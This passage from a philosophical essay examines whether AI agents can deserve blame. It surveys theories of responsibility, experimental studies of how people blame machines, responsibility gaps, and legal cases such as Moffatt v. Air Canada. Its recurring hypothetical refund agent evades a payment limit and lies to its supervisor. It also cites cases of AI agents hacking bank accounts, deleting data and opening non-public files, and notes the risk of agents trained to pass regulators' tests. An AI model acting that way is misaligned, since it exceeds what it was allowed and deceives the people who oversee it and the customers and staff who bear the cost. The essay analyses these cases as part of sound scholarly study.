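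If responsibility depends partly on how people respond to one another, it matters whose responses count and whether they can be mistaken. Courts in medieval France tried and hanged pigs for killing children. The courts were right that the pigs had killed the children, but most people now think they were wrong to treat a pig as a culprit. A community can also fail to blame someone it should, such as a landlord who cheats tenants from a despised minority. If being blameworthy just meant being blamed by one's community, the pigs would have been blameworthy and the landlord would not.

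Shoemaker defended a more careful view in 2017, comparing being blameworthy with being funny. On his account, funny things merit amusement, but no other shared feature explains why they are funny. Similarly, to be blameworthy in the accountability sense is to merit a kind of anger, and nobody could pick out the blameworthy without referring to human anger.

On Shoemaker's view, a whole community can be wrong about who merits anger, because meriting anger is different from causing it. An audience in a bad mood may not laugh at a funny joke, and prejudiced neighbours may feel no anger at the landlord although he merits it. Anger at the pig may be unmerited because the pig did not show contempt for anyone. But the view's standard of blame still depends on human emotions, so if careful, informed and unprejudiced people still disagreed about whether the refund agent merited anger, there might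 be no further fact to settle the question.

A defender of this kind of view also has to say whether blameworthiness would change if human emotions did. Byrne discusses a similar account of moral goodness, on which something is good if and only if an idealised, impartial human being would judge it to be good. On this account, a society that disagrees with the idealised judge is mistaken. If the account refers to human beings as they actually are, the moral facts would also have stayed the same if people's moral judgments had been different. An account of blame could refer to actual human beings in the same way, so that teaching everyone to resent refund agents would not make the agents blameworthy.

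In *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments* (1994), Wallace held that someone is responsible if and only if it would be appropriate to hold her responsible. He treated this as a moral question about fairness. It is unfair to blame someone who has done nothing wrong, or who lacks the ability to grasp moral reasons and control her behaviour accordingly. The pig lacked this ability, so blaming it would have been unfair even if everyone had been angry with it.

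Wallace's view therefore leaves more room for collective error than Shoemaker's. On his view, the supervisor and the developer must also both decide whether blaming the refund agent would be fair, which depends partly on what the agent understood and intended. If two interpretations of the agent remain equally good, the auditors cannot determine which is right by appealing to fairness, though they can use fairness to decide how to treat an agent whose intentions are indeterminate.

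Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel give relationships a larger role. They have written mainly about moral status, so applying their views to blame takes some extrapolation. Coeckelbergh extends his point about appearances to moral standing, which he thinks depends on particular social relations rather than on inner properties that people would have to discover first. Gunkel draws on the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who held that others make a claim on us before we know what they are. In *The Machine Question* (2012) and later work, Gunkel criticises the usual practice of establishing what something is before deciding how to treat it.

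If we apply this approach to blame, it becomes hard to say what the medieval courts got wrong. The pig appeared to them as a culprit, and they treated it as one. A relational theorist could still criticise the courts for cruelty, or argue that people live better together without such trials. These are good reasons to change the practice, but they do not show that the courts were mistaken about the pig. Showing that requires an appeal to what the pig could not understand or control.

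Neither philosopher has to accept that whatever a community blames is blameworthy. Coeckelbergh assumed in a 2020 paper on responsibility for AI that only humans can be responsible agents. But a defender of the sufficiency claim who used the relational view to justify blaming AI agents would make the community's responses decisive. The intentional stance would then have no special role, because a community's resentment might not depend on whether the stance predicts behavior well. A community might use the stance to predict its refund agents almost perfectly and never resent them, yet resent a river whose floods nobody could predict.

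## How people attribute intentions and blame to machines

Researchers have run experiments to test whether people who describe a machine as having a mind also blame it, and whether they then blame humans less. Participants usually read a short story about a harm, then rate the AI system and the people involved.

### Measuring the intentional stance

For *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* (2019), Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues showed 106 Italian speakers 34 picture stories about iCub, a humanoid robot. Each story had three photographs of the robot doing things like grasping an object or looking at a person. For each story, participants moved a slider between a mechanical explanation, such as a calibration process (scored 0), and a mental one, such as curiosity (scored 100).

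The average score was 40.73, so participants leaned slightly towards mechanical explanations. Average scores for individual stories ranged from 10 to 78. About 30% of the 89 participants who were unfamiliar with robots favoured mental explanations overall.

Marchesi and colleagues conclude that people sometimes take the intentional stance towards robots. Their main statistical test was weak because it compared the average score with 0, and someone who moved the slider at random would average about 50. The clustering of answers towards the two ends of the scale is stronger evidence. The experiment had no human comparison. The researchers tried to create one, but participants found it very strange to explain a person's behaviour mechanically.

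Datteri (2026) objects that current tests measure only whether people ascribe mental states to robots. Dennett's stance also involves treating the robot as rational, and people can ascribe mental states without doing that. Someone might say that the robot iCub dropped a ball because it was bored, without expecting it to do what best serves its goals. An experimenter could test whether participants treat a robot as rational by asking them what it will do next and checking whether they choose the most sensible action.

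### Whether laypeople can do without the stance

Some researchers who study human-robot interaction argue that the intentional stance is the only workable way for non-experts to understand complex artificial agents in everyday life. A customer cannot inspect the refund agent's code or training, but she can decide what to tell it by supposing that it wants to settle her complaint and does not yet know which part of the coffee machine broke. She does not have to believe that it really has a mind. These researchers would even let designers make an agent's behaviour look intentional, as long as the designers tell users beforehand that it is a machine.

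It is plausible that a customer has to ascribe goals to the agent when her request is unusual and she must work out how the agent will interpret it. It is less plausible that she always has to. Regular customers may learn that typing "speak to a person" twice brings a human, and they can use this rule without ascribing any goal to the agent. Many participants in Marchesi's study also preferred mechanical explanations, though they only had to explain the robot's behavior, not predict it.

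Even if the customer needs the intentional stance to predict the agent, she could predict it without blaming it. Telling her that the agent is a machine may not stop her from blaming it, since participants in the experiments on blame knew they were judging machines.

### Blame for robots that take risks

Live Science's *Humans Willing to Blame Robots for Causing Harm* describes an experiment in which researchers programmed a robot called Robovie to lie to college students about how many items they had found in a scavenger hunt. Many students became visibly upset and confronted the robot. Most of the students held it morally accountable, though less than they would a human and more than they would a vending machine.

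Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, gave 513 people a story in which a human, a group or a robot knowingly risked causing serious harm. Participants' judgments of wrongness and blame were relatively similar for all three. They could also say that the robot only "knew" about the risk, in scare quotes, but most did not.

In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, Kneer and Stuart varied a robot's abilities. Each of the 347 American participants read one version of a story about Jarvis, a robot that manages potato fields for a farming company. Jarvis uses a new fertilizer despite being aware of a 20% probability that it will pollute the groundwater. Many people fall ill in half of the versions, and nobody does in the other half.

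The simplest Jarvis has concepts such as potatoes and dollars, but not pollution or human health. An intermediate Jarvis has those concepts too, can hold a conversation, and forms hypotheses about what people are thinking. The most advanced Jarvis also has states somewhat like emotions. For example, it learns "distress" by associating it with a low battery.

Participants rated Jarvis and the company on seven-point scales. The table gives effect sizes as partial eta squared, which is the share of the variation in ratings associated with the type of robot, after excluding variation associated with the other factors in the experiment.

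| Rating | Effect on ratings of Jarvis | Effect on ratings of the company |
|---|---|---|
| Knew of the risk | 0.347 | 0.036 |
| Acted wrongly | 0.003 (not significant) | 0.071 |
| Deserves blame | 0.131 | 0.017 (not significant) |

Participants blamed the simplest Jarvis less than the other two and were less willing to say that it knew of the risk. This seems reasonable, because a robot with no concept of human health can hardly know that it is endangering it. Their judgments also roughly match premise 3 of the argument for the sufficiency claim, which requires an agent to represent what it does as harmful or forbidden.

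Emotion-like states made no significant difference. Kneer and Stuart suggest that participants cared most about the robot's ability to think about other minds. But the intermediate Jarvis had both this ability and the concepts of pollution and health, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered.

Kneer and Stuart also conclude that people blame a company less when it uses a more sophisticated robot. Participants did give the company less blame in that case, but the difference was small and just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.055). They were also judging the company's decision to put Jarvis in charge of the fields. That decision is more careless if the robot does not know what pollution is, so participants may have blamed the company more for a worse decision without transferring any blame from the robot.

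### Responsibility for bail decisions

People can hold an AI system responsible in one sense and not in another. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) distinguished eight kinds of responsibility in two experiments on bail decisions, with 200 and 194 American participants. In one experiment, either an AI program or a human judge advised the judge who decided whether to release a defendant. In the other, either the AI program or a human judge made the decision. Each participant read about eight real defendants and rated statements about the adviser or decision-maker from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree).

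Participants rated humans more than 0.2 points higher than AI programs on each of having the task, the authority, the necessary skills and an obligation to oversee the outcome. They rated humans and AI programs similarly on causing the outcome, deserving blame and owing compensation. They agreed most strongly that the adviser or decision-maker, whether human or AI, should justify its decisions.

This combination is odd because someone with less authority and skill usually deserves less blame for a bad result. Lima and colleagues suggest that participants may have based their blame mainly on who caused the outcome. Ratings are also more likely to be similar when people blame neither side much, and participants ascribed blame and compensation less than other kinds of responsibility. The experiments did not ask about the judge, so they cannot show whether following an AI adviser's advice reduces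 the judge's blame.

### Whether people move blame or add it

When people blame an AI agent, they may still blame the humans involved as much as they otherwise would, or they may shift some blame from the humans to the AI. An experiment can distinguish these possibilities only if participants rate each party on a separate scale, so that a high rating for the AI does not force a lower one for anyone else.

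*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies with British and American participants. In the first, 50 people read about Henry Brown, who asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". The AI decides to do this by hacking hundreds of bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI's blame at 78 and Brown's at 45. The effect size was 0.66, meaning that the average gap between a participant's two ratings was 0.66 times the standard deviation of those gaps.

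A second study, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided for itself:

| What happened | Blame for the AI | Blame for Brown | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown told the AI to hack the bank | 47 | 87 | 0.96 |
| Brown asked for money and the AI chose to hack | 74 | 50 | 0.48 |
| The AI chose both to seek money and to hack | 73 | 49 | 0.44 |

Participants blamed Brown much less when the AI chose the method, but this does not prove that they shifted blame to the AI. Brown made an innocent request in that story and ordered a crime in the other, so he deserved less blame anyway.

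The last two rows are a better test of whether people move blame from users to AI systems in proportion to the systems' independence. The AI has far more independence when it also chooses its own goal, yet the ratings hardly changed, and Brown's did not fall. This is surprising because in this version he never asked the AI to do anything. He only told it that he wanted to raise money for a political campaign.

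In the third study, the human and the AI swapped roles. A human who chose to hack the bank after an AI asked him for money got a blame rating of 94, compared with 74 for an AI that made the same choice. Participants gave a rating of 87 to a human who ordered the hack and 57 to an AI that ordered it. They were therefore willing to blame the AI, but less than a human who did the same thing.

The fourth study added the company that developed the AI. In one version, the company skipped security tests that might have revealed the danger. Participants considered the company a major cause of the loss. They rated Brown lower than participants in the second study had, but rated the AI about the same. This suggests that they moved some blame from one human party to another, while the blame they gave the AI was additional.

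In the fifth study, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. When the AI chose the method, people rated Brown's blame at 28, compared with 50 when the story treated the AI as one system. They rated the language model's blame at 70 and the tool's at 79, compared with 74 for the undivided AI. They therefore gave the machines more blame in total and Brown less. If people had a fixed amount of blame to share out, each component should have got less than the undivided AI.

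Brown's actions were no less blameworthy, so this looks like evidence that people will excuse a user because of how someone describes the machine. The comparison is imperfect because Carro and Lagnado recruited the two groups separately, and the later group was about eight years older on average. But that group was not generally lenient, since it gave Brown 93 when he ordered the hack.

Other researchers have found that AI involvement can reduce the responsibility people assign to humans. Carro and Lagnado cite a 2024 study in which Minjoo Joo found that people who perceived more of a mind in an AI system blamed it more and held the human less accountable. *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2022) describes a similar effect, in which people held users less responsible for racial bias in decisions made with AI.

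Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?* describes a study of drivers in which participants divided responsibility between a driver and an AI assistant that warned of danger, but not between a driver and an instrument without AI. It made no difference whether the assistant spoke or only made the steering wheel vibrate.

None of Carro and Lagnado's five studies compared mental and mechanical descriptions of the same act. The stories in the first two studies all say that the AI hacked bank accounts, and some say that it "took the initiative". An experimenter could describe the act this way to half the participants, and tell the rest that the model's output triggered a series of unauthorised transfers. If the first group blamed the AI more and Brown less, that would be direct evidence that taking the intentional stance shifts blame.

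### When participants can no longer blame the AI

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four cases involving generative AI. Each juror divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. The researchers then told the jurors that an AI system cannot legally be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

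Of the 190 jurors who passed the comprehension checks in both cases, 36% gave the AI some fault in at least one. They did so more often in a case where it deleted business data, much as the server agent deleted the customer's backup. One juror gave the AI 65% of the fault there because it had not checked with anyone first. Another gave it 35%, saying it could delete files only if its deployer allowed it to.

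Three jurors who initially gave the same answer in another case then redistributed the AI's share in very different ways:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One juror afterwards | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Another juror afterwards | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| The other juror afterwards | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The juror who ultimately assigned 55% of the blame to the deployer held the company responsible for whatever its AI did. The juror who chose 47% kept the human parties' shares in the same proportions as before. The juror who chose 30% blamed the deployer less than at first and more than doubled the victim's share.

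In 71 of the 97 answers that had given the AI some fault, the victim or the user ended up with more fault than before. Much of this increase came from scaling the remaining shares up to 100%, but in 26 of the 95 answers where the effect of scaling could be calculated, the victim or the user gained more than scaling would explain. So jurors often did not treat the AI's fault as belonging to its deployer.

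The jurors' shares of fault had to total 100%, so any share they gave the AI reduced someone else's. Their answers therefore do not show whether they had initially moved blame from others to the AI or added to the total. They were also judging legal fault, after training on questions such as whether each party had taken reasonable care. A juror could think the AI had fallen short of that standard without thinking it deserved resentment.

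Nguyen and colleagues found at most a weak link between how much fault jurors assigned to the AI and how much of a mind they saw in AI systems. The correlations were 0.12 for planning and self-control and 0.11 for pain and pleasure, and neither was clearly different from zero. This need not conflict with Kneer and Stuart's results, because the jurors rated the AI systems they used in daily life, not the ones in the cases. A juror who sees little sign of a mind in her own chatbot may still think the AI in a case should have known better.

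### What judgments of blame can show about desert

The stories include as fact much of what is hardest to find out about a real AI agent. Participants read that the AI "decided, autonomously" to hack a bank, but the supervisor of the refund agent has no such account of why it split a payment. High ratings therefore show that people are willing to blame an AI that makes harmful choices, but not that any existing AI agent makes choices of the kind that deserve blame.

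It is also unclear what participants mean by "blame". People blame fog for a delayed flight without resenting it, meaning only that the fog caused the delay. In the story about Brown's innocent request, participants rated the AI almost the same for causing the loss as for deserving blame, so some may have made little distinction between the two. When Brown ordered the hack, however, they rated the AI 62 as a cause and 47 for blame, so they did not always treat the two as the same.

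These experiments are more useful as evidence about the ordinary concept of blame. Himma thinks it makes no sense to censure something without consciousness, yet many participants seem willing to do it. In Kneer and Stuart's experiment, a robot's understanding of the risk affected participants' judgments, but its simulated emotions did not. A philosopher who says that blame requires feelings therefore has to explain why people readily blame machines without first establishing that the machines feel anything. She could reply that these people are mistaken, as medieval courts were when they tried pigs for crimes.

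She would have some evidence for this reply. Whether Brown deserves blame cannot depend on whether the story describes the AI as one system or two, so if the description alone changed how people rated him, at least one group misjudged him. People could still be mostly right about simpler cases, but we would need an independent reason to think so.

In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, about a third of the jurors gave an AI system some fault and the rest gave it none. A relational account of responsibility might give people's responses more authority, but anyone who wanted to let the community decide would still have to say which responses to follow.

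## Whether blaming AI agents fills responsibility gaps or excuses humans

When an AI agent does serious harm and no human seems to deserve the blame, philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Some people hope to fill such gaps by holding the agent accountable. Others fear that this would excuse the people who built and used it.

### Machines that learn

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, began with the way people ordinarily assign responsibility for machines. They hold the operator responsible if the machine works as specified, and the manufacturer if it does not. If a man burns down his house with a candle, people blame him, but if the candle explodes, they blame whoever made it. Matthias explained this by control. Someone who knows what a device will do can decide how to use it. In outline, he argued:

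1. People can fairly hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough knowledge and control of it.
2. A machine that learns while it works changes its own rules, so its manufacturer cannot foresee or control everything it does.
3. The operator did not choose those rules either, and she often cannot supervise the machine, because it is too fast or has information that she lacks.
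4. So such a machine will do some things for which people cannot fairly hold anyone responsible.

One of Matthias's examples is an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog. It learns that galloping saves battery, then runs into a small child and injures him. The parents only switched it on, and the manufacturer did not program it to gallop. Matthias thought mistakes like this were unavoidable, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors. He also thought it was unrealistic to give up such machines, since simpler ones could not do the same work.

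The refund agent fits this description only partly, since its weights do not change while it handles complaints. But nobody explicitly programmed it to split payments or lie to its supervisor, and perhaps nobody foresaw that it would.

The argument is weakest on what a manufacturer has to foresee. Sony could not have known that the dog would hit this child on this day, but it could have foreseen that a toy that changes its own gait might hit someone. Matthias replied that statistics do not guarantee against error, even if they show that 97% of lifts run almost perfectly. That is true, but people often blame someone for taking a risk without claiming that she knew what would happen. Matthias conceded in a note that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without properly advertising their dangers. List also denies that unpredictability alone absolves manufacturers and operators.

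Some apparent responsibility gaps therefore disappear when people look at what humans did earlier. For example, anyone who set up the shop's payment software could have noticed that it did not enforce the refund limit on whole orders.

Other cases are harder because everyone took reasonable care. Matthias describes a program that checks patients for lung cancer where no experienced pathologist is available. Its designers made it err towards false alarms, because missing a cancer is worse. If it wrongly tells a healthy woman that she has cancer, it is hard to say who acted badly. But this may not be a responsibility gap, because a careful pathologist might have made the same mistake without deserving blame.

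List uses a definition from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich that takes account of this. A responsibility gap occurs when something that can act, but is not itself responsible, does something a normal human would have been responsible for, and nobody else is fully responsible for it. The refund agent's lie is a better candidate for a gap than the false alarm, because people would blame a clerk who told the same lie. If the developers and the shop had tested the agent thoroughly and found no sign that it would lie, the supervisor might have nobody to blame.

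### The wish to punish

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), Danaher distinguished between having no one to compensate the victims of harm done by a robot and having no one who deserves punishment for it. He thought the first problem comparatively easy to deal with, but argued that robots would also create the second, which he called a retribution gap.

When someone is harmed, people tend to look for a culprit and want a punishment that fits the crime. Danaher cites experiments by Carlsmith and Darley in which people who said they favoured deterrence still chose punishments based on what the offender deserved. As robots do more, they will cause more harm, and people will look for someone to punish. Danaher doubts that robots have the mental capacities to deserve punishment. Their makers usually neither intended the harm nor recklessly ignored the risk, and when a large team builds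 a robot, each member may have had little control over the result.

Someone who believes in retribution could object that there is no gap, because if no one deserves punishment, no one is escaping a punishment they deserve. Danaher accepts this, but thinks the unsatisfied wish to punish is dangerous. It may lead people to punish scapegoats, or to lose respect for courts that seem to let wrongdoers go free. It could also help opponents of retribution, since the public might become more willing to consider other responses to harm.

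*Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) challenges the wish for retribution itself. It treats the intuition that wrongdoers should suffer as deontological, meaning that it does not depend on consequences, and then questions whether such intuitions are reliable. If the argument succeeds, people have less reason to try to satisfy the wish. But bad arguments for punishment can still persuade people, so the danger of scapegoating would remain.

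People might satisfy their wish for a culprit by punishing the robot. In the sitcom *Fawlty Towers*, the hotel owner Basil Fawlty thrashes his broken-down car with a branch. Danaher thinks that people who punished robots in this spirit would be fooling themselves that they had found a culprit. Manufacturers that wanted to avoid blame could exploit this self-deception. In one study he cites, people held a delivery robot more responsible when it had more autonomy and less responsible when it explained what it was doing. Such manufacturers would therefore have a reason to build robots that seemed independent and explained little.

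### Too few responsible people or too many

In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman distinguishes between people who doubt that responsibility gaps exist, people who accept them but are not very concerned, and people who think they are a serious problem. Tigard denies that they exist, as the title of his 2020 paper, *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, makes clear. Gogoshin names Himmelreich, Robillard and Königs among those who accept that the gaps exist but find them unproblematic.

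Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI leaves us with too many responsible people, not too few. By "responsible" he means answerable rather than blameworthy. In his view, someone is answerable for a harm if she caused it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even if she did nothing wrong.

He borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a careful lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. It would be callous for the driver to say that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an explanation, even if he can only tell them that he did his best.

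Kiener then considers a self-driving car. Carol wrote software that speeds the car up when the road looks clear, but the software sometimes mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, who owns the car, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car accelerates, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone, but Kiener thinks Carol and Dan both have to answer for it. The same may be true of the testers, the regulators and anyone else who contributed.

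This is convincing about who owes an explanation, but it does not solve Danaher's problem. The lorry driver is answerable but does not deserve blame, so many people can be answerable for a harm even when there is nobody to resent. Whether an AI agent could fill a gap therefore depends on whether people need someone to explain the harm or someone to resent for it.

### Answering

The shop assistant who lost $140 in wages may want to know why, and the refund agent can easily produce an explanation. A paper summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute argues that a machine could at best describe the causes of what it did, because it is incapable of moral reasoning and justification. Language models make this claim harder to defend, since they can write a justification as easily as a list of causes. But the agent has already given its supervisor one false explanation, so there is no special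 reason to trust the next.

List suggests one way to check such explanations. Regulators could require an AI system to have an "ethical black box", an idea he takes from Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka. Like an aircraft's flight recorder, it would continuously record what the system sensed and what was happening inside it. Investigators could compare the agent's account with the record.

Even a truthful agent could answer only for its own part. The assistant may also ask why the shop makes her pay for an agent's mistakes, and only the manager can justify that policy. Similarly, in June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the company answered for it at a hearing in October. The agent might have helped explain why it opened the files, but it could not have justified the precautions OpenAI had or had not taken.

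### Compensating

The refund agent has no money of its own. In 2017 a European Parliament report recommended that the European Commission consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", which would have to make good any damage they caused. List points out that an AI system with such duties might need assets or insurance, which people would have to supply, at least at first.

Suppose the shop gives its agent $10,000 to pay claims, and the agent then costs customers $60,000. If they can claim only from the agent, they lose $50,000, and the shop has protected itself by making the agent a legal person. If they can also claim from the shop, they get their money whether or not the agent is a legal person.

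Danaher thinks existing legal tools could provide most of the compensation victims need. Under strict liability, a company has to pay for certain harms even if it was not at fault. Vicarious liability could make the shop pay for what its agent did, as employers pay for their employees' mistakes. The public could also contribute to an insurance fund.

Vicarious liability may require that the agent acted badly in some sense, but that doesn't have to mean it deserves blame. One of List's reviewers pointed out that negligence law judges conduct by an objective standard, so a court might find that an AI system acted unreasonably without treating it as a moral agent.

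### Deserving blame

List thinks that AI systems could one day be responsible, but rejects the argument that people should hold AI agents accountable because otherwise no one would be. A hurricane may do enormous damage for which humans bear little responsibility, but that is no reason to hold the hurricane responsible, because only something with the right capacities can be.

The need for someone to blame is therefore no evidence that the refund agent deserves blame. If the agent does deserve it, there was never a gap in Himmelreich's sense, because the agent was responsible all along. Otherwise, blaming the agent leaves the gap in place and makes it harder to notice.

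### Preventing repetition

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Floridi and Sanders point out that people can modify or delete an artificial agent that behaves badly, even if they cannot work out which humans were responsible. They hope this will make people less likely to insist on holding a human responsible.

But changing the machine may not be enough. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, massively overdosed six patients, which contributed to the deaths of three. Its software had errors, but the manufacturer had also tested it inadequately, exaggerated its reliability and failed to investigate accident reports properly. The machine gave so many cryptic error messages that one operator had learned to ignore them. Correcting only the software would have left patients in danger.

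For the same reason, the shop should fix the payment software as well as retrain the refund agent, and perhaps ask why approval takes a day. If the investigators stop once they have found the agent at fault, they may never examine the software or the approval delay.

### Whether the machine's guilt excuses anyone

The philosopher Deborah Johnson argued in 2006 that artefacts are never moral agents on their own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks computer systems matter morally because their design and use reflect people's intentions, but that they have no mental states or freely chosen purposes. They would do nothing if people did not design, install and instruct them. She warns that treating them as independent moral agents turns our attention away from those people and leaves it unclear who should make amends.

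An interpretivist would reject Johnson's claim that computers have no mental states. Also, neither the shop nor the developers wanted the refund agent to lie, so it is hard to find anyone's intention behind the lie. List compares AI systems with grown children, whose parents largely shaped them but are not normally responsible for what they do. However, Johnson could be wrong about what AI agents are and still be right that blaming them helps companies avoid blame. List shares this worry and thinks nobody should escape the consequences of a harmful decision by saying that "the algorithm did it". One of the experiments on blame suggests that the danger is real, since people seemed to judge a user more leniently merely because of how a story described the AI system.

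Joint wrongdoing shows why the excuse fails. Suppose two clerks rob the till together, and one distracts the manager while the other takes the money. Neither can claim to be only half to blame. Kiener quotes the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who wrote that "responsibility is not to be cut up, like a pie". Having an accomplice does not excuse or justify what either clerk did, so each can be fully responsible without being solely responsible.

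Compensation has a fixed total, unlike the resentment involved in blame. If one clerk repays the whole $1,000, the manager has nothing left to recover from the other. This may be one reason people think of blame as a fixed amount.

The shop and its agent are more like a negligent employer and a dishonest employee than like two robbers. Suppose a manager gives a clerk the keys to the safe even though two of his previous employers warned her that he steals, and he takes $5,000. He is to blame for the theft, but his guilt doesn't lessen her blame for ignoring the warnings. Likewise, if the shop had ignored reports that its refund agent evaded limits, it would be to blame for ignoring them, whatever blame the agent deserved.

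Relying too much on a machine can itself be a fault. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a military aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The crews of two nearby warships had identified the airliner correctly but did not challenge the *Vincennes*, because they thought its Aegis defence system gave its crew better information. Even if the system had been a moral agent, the officers on those two ships would still have failed to speak up.

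A better defense of the companies is that they were careful. People often excuse a manager who hired a well-recommended clerk and checked the till every week. Perhaps a shop would deserve similar leniency if it had good evidence that its agent cared about the assistant's wages. But the shop would be excused because of its own caution, not the agent's guilt, since equally good evidence that a mindless machine was reliable would excuse it just as well.

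The defender might also point out that someone else's free choice can limit a person's responsibility. A shop that sells a kitchen knife is not usually to blame if the buyer stabs someone. A developer that sells refund agents to many shops could make a similar argument, though it trained the agent and the knife seller did not train the buyer. The shop using the agent has a weaker case, because the agent was doing the shop's work with the shop's money.

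### Moffatt v. Air Canada and AB 316

Air Canada tried a version of this excuse. Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada's 'remarkable' denial of liability* reports that Jake Moffatt booked a flight in November 2022 after a grandmother's death. A chatbot on the airline's website suggested that customers could apply for bereavement fares after booking. Employees later told Moffatt that the airline did not allow this, and Moffatt claimed the $880 difference.

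According to Business Law Today, Air Canada admitted that its chatbot had used "misleading words" and said it had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot, but refused to pay. It argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

In February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found for Moffatt. Mondaq's *It was my chatbot not me* reports that it did so because Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care and had negligently given false information, and Moffatt had relied on it and lost money. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024) adds that the tribunal considered it reasonable to rely on the chatbot. In the decision, as quoted in Foster & Company's *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149 (CanLII)*, the tribunal said the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, when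 it was "still just a part of Air Canada's website".

The case is a weak precedent for AI agents. Lenczner Slaght (2024) notes that an employee represented the airline, and that nobody seems to have offered evidence about what the chatbot was or who designed it. The claim that the chatbot was a separate entity was the tribunal's interpretation of the airline's argument. The chatbot also did nothing more than answer a question, whereas an agent that issues refunds and books couriers would be harder to describe as just part of a website.

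However, even if the chatbot had been a separate person who deserved blame, Moffatt could still have had a good claim against Air Canada. The airline's argument covered its human representatives too, but companies are often liable for what their staff tell customers at work.

Under AB 316, a California law that took effect on 1 January 2026, someone who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend a lawsuit by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that others were also at fault.

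The law therefore leaves room for much of Matthias's argument. A company cannot escape liability just by saying that its agent acted alone, but it can still argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent did. A court would then decide whether the company should have foreseen that kind of harm, even if it could not have foreseen the particular act. AB 316 applies to defendants in lawsuits, so it does not settle whether the agent deserves blame.

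### Licensing agents for high-stakes work

List proposes that regulators act before any harm occurs, by permitting autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems are fit to be held responsible or legal representatives take full responsibility for them. The operator might also have to provide money or insurance to cover fines and compensation. Where a system cannot be made responsible, List suggests that its owners or operators could be strictly liable.

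List would apply a similar rule to powerful companies. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found that the company had terrible safety procedures, but nobody seemed to bear adequate legal responsibility. Theorists of group agency often conclude that people should hold the company itself responsible in such cases. List wants companies to show in advance that they have procedures for judging right and wrong and acting on those judgments.

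Engineers could try to make an AI system a moral agent by programming moral rules into it or by training it on examples of moral decisions. List thinks rules make it easier to verify what the system will do, but writing down all the rules it needs is extremely hard. A trained system may come closer to human judgment, but is harder to verify. Developers of language models rely heavily on training, so a regulator would have difficulty verifying what their systems will do. She would also have to worry that a company had trained its agent to pass her tests.

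Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, accepts that people may be able to build machines that compete with humans as moral agents, but she sees no good reason to do so.

It is easier to transfer responsibility to a human or a company than to hold the AI agent itself responsible. Victims then have someone who must answer to them and compensate them, and a regulator doesn't have to settle what the agent understands. But a contract can transfer liability without transferring blame. A representative who agreed to answer for an agent, and was paid for it, can fairly be made to compensate its victims, but it would still be unfair to resent her for what the agent did if she had no control over it.

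Danaher has the same concern about holding senior managers responsible for their robots in the way that military commanders are held responsible for their troops. The Allies executed Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese commander in the Second World War, for crimes his troops committed in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly didn't know about the crimes. Many people think this was unjust. Danaher adds that a rule that is too strict could discourage companies from developing useful robots, such as cars that would reduce road deaths.

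List's proposal may also encourage companies to spend money on making their agents look like moral agents, which he may not want. If a company can show that its agent is a moral agent, it can obtain a licence without accepting full responsibility for it. Regulators could avoid this by requiring a human or a company to accept liability in every case, and there is good reason to do so because victims need compensation just as much whether or not the agent deserves blame.
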